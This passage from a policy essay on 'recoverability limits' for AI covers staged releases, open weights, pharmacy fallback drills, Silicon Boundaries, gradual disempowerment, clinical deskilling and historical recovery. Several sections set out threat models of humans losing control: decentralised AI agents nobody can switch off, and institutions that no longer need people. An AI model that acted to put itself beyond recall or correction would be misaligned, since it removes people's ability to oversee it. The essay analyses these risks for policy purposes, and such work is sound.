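Staged access limits how far usage can grow during a failure. Suppose the developer lets usage double only at the start of each stage, and each stage lasts at least as long as a recovery. Usage can then double at most once before the recovery is complete, so the pharmacies can safely let the model handle up to half of what the fallback can. Raman and colleagues argue that making developers prove their models are safe could encourage them to release models in stages. This helps only if each stage lasts long enough for failures to appear. A one-week trial would probably not have exposed a fault that takes two months to notice.

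For open weights, the time needed to stop the cause is effectively infinite, so if criminals use an open model to find software flaws, recovery depends on repairing the software. Raman and colleagues note that such repairs are often faster and cheaper than new physical defences against biological or chemical weapons. They therefore suggest it may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for those weapons than for cyberattacks.

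Judging each open release only by how much risk it adds to the models already available can hide a large cumulative increase. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 10%, ten releases in a row could multiply it by about 2.6. A developer can withdraw earlier versions of a hosted model, but can't recall an open model once others have downloaded it.

However, open weights can make it easier to recover from other disturbances. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, has an outage or withdraws the model. People who worry about misuse will therefore tend to prefer hosted models, while those who worry about depending on one company may prefer open ones. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (average score −0.42), while other participants tended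 to favour them (average score 0.52).

Even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw once it is embedded in a critical service. If pharmacies use such a model for their checks, the developer may be able to switch it off in a minute, but restoring reliable checks could take weeks. The pharmacies should test whether they can work without the model before they embed it.

### Delay, competitors and hidden dependence

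A strict limit can lead to more injuries than it prevents. Suppose the model's checks prevent one serious injury for every 100,000 prescriptions. If the pharmacies hold usage at 20,000 prescriptions a day for two months instead of 80,000, they fail to prevent 36 injuries. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure in that time is 1%, the failure would have to cause more than 3,600 injuries to justify the delay on expected loss alone. A supporter of the limit would have to argue that the failure could be that bad, or that nobody can estimate its probability well enough to rely on the comparison.

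Instead of waiting, the pharmacies can train more staff or shorten the recovery time. Halving it from 60 days to 30 would double the usage they can allow, from 20,000 to 40,000. Both options cost money, as do monitoring and security for AI systems. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and reports that stronger security has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A recovery-time limit still gives a company a reason to invest in these improvements, because each one lets it release more.

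Developers also worry that their competitors will not wait. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. But Koessler and colleagues warn that when companies account for the systems they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

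The argument is strongest for dangers that a rival can create on its own. If criminals can get the same help with a weapon from another company's model, one developer's restraint achieves little. The argument is weaker for the pharmacies' dependence on a particular model, because a rival's release doesn't shorten the time they need to recover from losing it. Competition still matters, because the pharmacies might switch to a supplier that doesn't ask for a fallback. Regulators could prevent this by making the pharmacies responsible for having a fallback, whichever supplier they choose.

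That would also help with dependence that the developer can't see. A developer can count the requests its model receives, but often doesn't know whether a request comes from a student experimenting or a pharmacy that has dismissed its checkers. Some customers use the model through another company's software, so the developer may not know who they are.

The calculation needs information from both the developer and the pharmacies. The developer can state how quickly it will detect a failure, warn customers and withdraw the model. The pharmacies can estimate how long they need to restore reliable checks and how long their patients can wait. Suppose the developer promises a warning within two days of a failure, and the pharmacies need another two days to bring in staff. If patients can wait only three days, the model fails the test, because recovery could take four.

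Both sides have a reason to give optimistic figures, since an honest one might delay a profitable release. The surveyed experts shared this worry. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest are a concern (1.54). An independent auditor could check a recovery time by switching off the model for a few pharmacies, without telling them the date, and timing how long they take to restore the checks. To test detection, the auditor could slip known dangerous combinations into the system under another pharmacist's supervision and time how long anyone takes to notice that the model has missed them.

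## Recoverability limits for the effects of AI on society

When a pharmacy chain loses the AI model that checks its prescriptions, other pharmacies can take its patients, regulators can investigate and courts can decide who pays. A whole society has far less outside help. It has to notice its own mistakes, agree on a response and carry it out, and AI could weaken its ability to do so.

### What a society needs to correct its mistakes

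Societies stopped putting lead in petrol, though it took decades. Scientists measured the harm and published their results despite the industry's objections. Governments banned leaded petrol and could enforce the bans, and refiners knew how to make petrol without lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

That correction needed four capacities, one for each part of the recovery time. To detect a problem, people need reliable information and experts who can safely give unwelcome news. To decide what to do, they need institutions whose decisions the losing side accepts. To stop the cause, they need some power over whoever profits from it, such as votes, courts, taxes or strikes. To restore what they lost, they need skills, tools and suppliers that still work.

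AI could weaken a society's ability to recover from harm. Convincing fabricated evidence makes real harm harder to detect. Officials who rely on an AI system for advice may be unable to judge a proposal to restrict it. Workers have little to gain from a strike if their employer can replace them with software. When AI takes over a task, people's skills fade from lack of use.

A society that loses a tenth of its income can earn it back if it keeps these capacities, but a society without them may be unable to recover from its next loss, even if its income is intact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until a single event triggers a catastrophe.

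### Silicon Boundaries

Thomä and Caldecott, specialists in sustainable finance, have proposed a counterpart to planetary boundaries for AI and related technologies, including social media and robots. Their first report on these Silicon Boundaries, from March 2026, sorts more than thirty possible boundaries into nine categories: information, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, health, security, financial stability, rights, and the environment. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's web page for the project, *Silicon Boundaries*, now gives the total as 45. The boundaries have no numerical thresholds yet, and the group is still working on them.

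Thomä and Caldecott define a boundary as the point where the technologies' contribution to instability outweighs their benefits. They warn that crossing it can sometimes lead to changes from which society cannot recover. But society can reach the point of no recovery before or after it crosses this boundary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using u units of AI brings a country benefits of 8u and causes u² of harm through instability. The harm exceeds the benefits once u is above 8. If the last people who can run the power grid by hand retire when u reaches 3, the country loses its ability to recover while the benefits (24) are still much larger than the harm (9). If instead all the harm comes from phone apps that the government could ban in a week, the country can still recover when u is 9, although it would have been better off with no AI.

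The definition is also too lenient for someone who cares only about harms and benefits. In this example, the net benefit peaks at 16 when u is 4 and falls to zero when u is 8. Every unit between 4 and 8 does more harm than good, so an economist would stop at 4.

One item on the list is much closer to a recoverability limit because it sets the boundary at the loss of control itself, whatever the benefits. Under rights and dignity, Thomä and Caldecott include AI systems that nobody can switch off, such as agents that run on many computers with no central control. They describe a society that can no longer recall or correct these systems even when the harm is obvious.

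In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä stresses that these boundaries move, unlike the physical thresholds of the climate. A society can absorb more AI before reaching them if it has better regulation, digital literacy and robust institutions, and less if its institutions are weak.

AI can weaken the institutions that determine how much AI use a society could recover from. Suppose a society uses 60 units of AI and could recover from any level up to 100. If use grows by 5 units a year, the margin lasts eight years. If weakening institutions also lower the threshold by 3 units a year, the margin lasts only five years, but someone who tracked AI use alone would still expect it to last eight.

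The March report's estimates of harm do not locate any threshold either. For example, it cites research linking loneliness to a 26% higher risk of death, and suggests that a tipping point could spread a comparable harm to most of the population. That gives some idea of how bad the result might be, but not of how much technology would cause it or whether people could reverse it. The list is a useful guide to what researchers should measure, and the report presents it as a start.

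### How institutions could stop answering to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how a society could lose its ability to correct itself without any AI system rebelling. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly for the visible reason that people vote, choose what to buy and complain, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

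The process could begin with ordinary competition, as companies replace workers with AI because their rivals have done so. Wages make up a smaller share of the economy, and the government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from people. It then has less reason to invest in their education or health. If it also automates the police and army, it no longer depends on human officers who might refuse an order. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

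People would lose the leverage a general strike gives them if they produced little of a country's output. If human workers produce 60% of output, a complete strike cuts a country's output by 60% for as long as it lasts, but if they produce 5%, the government can wait for the strike to end.

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison is helpful, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Pensioners also have great political influence in many countries, although most of them no longer work. However, the governments in both cases still need human officials,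 police and soldiers, so neither case shows what would happen if AI replaced them too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having one institution compensate for another only moves the problem. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend entirely on the state's willingness to keep paying, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

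People might not notice the danger, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure even basic needs. A relatively disempowered society may look acceptable but already be unable to prevent absolute disempowerment. Heitzig and colleagues call such a state an abyss.

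The argument is mainly conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes irreversible, and they list the thresholds as a question for research.

### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance, because they include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, form opposing movements and fight over AI, as they have over earlier technologies.

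Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. So the disagreement is largely about whether people's ability to push back shrinks along with their influence.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let h be people's influence over their institutions, from 0 to 1, and p the influence that AI takes away each year. If people need influence to win back influence, then

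$$\frac{dh}{dt} = r\,h\,(1-h) - p$$

where r measures how hard they push back. If they push back in proportion to what they have lost, however little influence remains, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = r\,(1-h) - p$$

With an invented r of 0.2 per year, the results are:

| Influence lost to AI each year, p | If pushing back requires influence | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Settles at 82%, but disappears if it ever falls below 18% | Settles at 85%, even after a severe loss |
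| 0.06 | Falls from 82% to nothing in about 47 years | Settles at 70% |

Only the first version has a recoverability threshold. In that version, if p rises to 0.06 when people's influence is at 82%, they can still recover by halving p at any point in the next 42 years. But nothing dramatic happens for most of that time, so they may see no reason to hurry.

Evidence from the present cannot easily show which version is right. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried to restrict encryption software, and courts and officials eventually reversed most of the restrictions. That correction succeeded, but the government still needed the work and votes of the people who made it. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about what happens once the government no longer needs people's work and votes.

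Resistance may also do damage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, and that could happen before the AI arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank will fail, withdraw their money, and make it fail. His criticism is therefore a reason to think that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but not that recovery is more likely, because a society could instead lose its institutions in a conflict over AI.

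### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Other critics doubt that AI will change society fast enough to outrun its institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that major economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work. Even if invention becomes very fast, changes in how people work depend on habits, training, laws and the structure of organisations.

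Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and the way people worked. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since, so it is better evidence that people can have access to a tool without relying on it than of how much they rely on AI now.

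Slow adoption helps if institutions respond faster than they weaken. Rasmussen's regulators, who needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, could revise them several times during a change that took 40 years. But slowness alone is not enough. In the model above, no single year looks like an emergency, so people lose all their influence over the course of almost 50 years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar point about AI's economic effects. It accepts that these effects may be gradual at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI like earlier technologies. The fish stock also changes slowly when it first falls below its critical size.

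Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, noting that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable. He was much more worried about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose building resilience, meaning a better ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, for example through stronger cyber defences for schools, hospitals and power grids.

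They also explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict a few companies by order, but resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is awkward for their position, because the institutions they rely on to adapt are already struggling to do so. By November 2026 they were more explicit about this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and call institutions an important source of stability, but they also write that institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

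Like supporters of recoverability limits, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of expected loss for catastrophic AI risks, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to derive the probabilities. But they favor measures that help whether or not the worst fears are right, rather than government bans on whatever might prove irreversible.

### Human skill after AI use

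Some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors search the colon for growths. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. Doctors remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, so finding more of them prevents more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

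In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI, and counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
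| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss of skill.

The fall in detection in Poland may have causes other than AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal changes and differences between patients as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

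The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a small improvement to a fall of about five percentage points. The studies also counted different things. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly small growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would leave out.

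AI may help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

So researchers have not yet established a trend for this skill, let alone a threshold, which would depend on how quickly doctors could relearn it. Suppose a country has 900 of these doctors, patients can tolerate poorer examinations for five years, and each doctor who can work without AI can retrain one colleague a year. If only the original experts teach, the country needs 150 of them to retrain the rest in time. If retrained doctors can teach too, the number of experts doubles every year and 29 are enough. If 30 of the 900 retire each year and all their replacements learn only with AI, the country crosses the threshold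 after 25 to 29 years. Until then, it could retrain all the younger doctors within five years, even if none of them could work without AI.

### Suppliers, wages and essential services

The number of AI suppliers is easier to measure than skill, but it does not determine a threshold by itself. If n suppliers of equal size serve a country and one fails, the others can replace it only if each can raise its output by a fraction 1/(n − 1). That is about 11% with ten suppliers, 25% with five, and 100% with two. Customers also have to be able to switch before the harm becomes irreversible.

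Having several suppliers helps less if they share a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They warn that many applications built on one AI model could share a flaw in the same way, and that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make this worse. Thomä and Caldecott compare technology companies to the "Seven Sisters", the oil companies that once controlled about 85% of the world's oil reserves. Such a figure measures an industry's concentration, but not whether its customers could cope with losing a supplier.

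Researchers have long records of labour's share of income, but nobody knows the threshold below which workers would lose their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share had stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over one task after another, and wages rise at first but collapse before AI can do everything. The rising wages Thompson noted are therefore consistent with both a harmless future and the early part of this scenario. A better indicator might be what governments would lose if people stopped working or paying taxes, since that is closer to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

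The ability to run essential services without AI is the most promising candidate for a recoverability limit, because people can test it. The threshold is the point where restoring a service takes longer than people can manage without it. A hospital, waterworks or payment network can estimate both times with a drill, but estimates for one service do not give a threshold for the whole country.

Services also depend on each other, so they can fail together even if each passes its own test. Suppose an AI failure cuts the power, and the electricity company needs two days to restore it by hand. The waterworks then need another day to restart. If hospitals store enough water for two days, they run out a day before the supply returns, even though the waterworks restart within a day of getting power. A national test would have to account for these dependencies.

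The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) considers international "red lines" for several dangers, including autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Drills could make such a line more precise. For example, it could allow AI to run a waterworks only while drills show that the staff can take over within a day.

### Recovery after past collapses

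After past disasters, societies have recovered some things and permanently lost others. Writing disappeared from Greece for about four centuries after the Mycenaean palaces collapsed around 1200 BC. Greeks later adopted a new alphabet, but they never restored the old script or the palace administrations that had used it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier size. Yet governments and churches continued to function, and many surviving labourers earned more because workers were scarce.

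These cases show why a claim about recovery must specify what has to recover. Medieval Europe lost much of its population but kept its institutions, while Greece's institutions collapsed and it eventually built different ones. In both cases, recovery took far longer than the lifetimes of the people who suffered the disaster.

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared prehistoric population records spanning 30,000 years and found that populations that had suffered frequent downturns were better at resisting later ones and recovering from them. This fits the idea behind running drills, that practice preserves the ability to recover. But populations that died out early had no chance to suffer many downturns, so survival may explain part of the pattern. Population size is also only a rough guide to whether institutions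 recovered.

For gradual disempowerment, the historical evidence is weaker still. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest past regimes depended on people, and eventually failed if they could not meet people's basic needs. Collapse was terrible, but it ended some harmful systems. A state that ran on AI might not collapse when its people suffered, and no such state has existed. Past recoveries are therefore better evidence about rebuilding after a disaster than about escaping from a system that no longer needs its population.

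### Who decides what to protect

All these limits depend on the acceptable set, and people disagree about what kind of society is acceptable. The Silicon Boundaries project mainly addresses investors, companies and governments, and describes trust and health partly as conditions for financial returns. A trade union or a religious community might choose other categories. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* describes a proposal that puts more weight on fair access to AI and preventing concentrated power, but it gives no thresholds either.

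Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They recommend policies that people with very different values can accept. Protecting capacities such as independent courts and working hospitals is more likely to win wide support than limiting how much time people may spend with chatbots. But maintaining even a modest reserve of human skill costs money.

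An average can improve even if some people never recover. Suppose 100 people earn the same income, and AI raises the incomes of 90 of them by 20% while the other ten permanently lose half of theirs. Average income rises by 13%. Thomä and Caldecott describe a similar outcome on a larger scale in their "Gilded Cage" scenario, where technology creates winners and losers and contains the political consequences. The losers would then have no way to change the arrangement, while a measure of overall stability would show no problem. A limit could prevent this by setting a separate recovery time for each group, as the combined definition does for the insurance firm's clients.

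A limit can also protect arrangements that deserve to change. A limit set in 1450 might have protected the share of books that scribes copied by hand, which would have preserved their skill and kept books too expensive for most people. A minimum for labour's share of income could keep people in jobs they dislike when they might prefer to own part of the machines and work less. Protecting people's ability to change course is safer than protecting current levels. For example, a government could ask whether voters who wanted to end a particular use of AI could do so within one parliamentary term, with the staff and suppliers that would remain.

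Enforcing a limit creates its own danger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state protects its citizens from manipulation by deciding what they may read, it becomes less accountable to them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would permanently extend government power, because each new technology would seem to call for more controls. Their examples include the FBI's expansion of surveillance in response to terrorists' use of dynamite. A government that asks for such powers should therefore have to show that voters and courts could still take them back.
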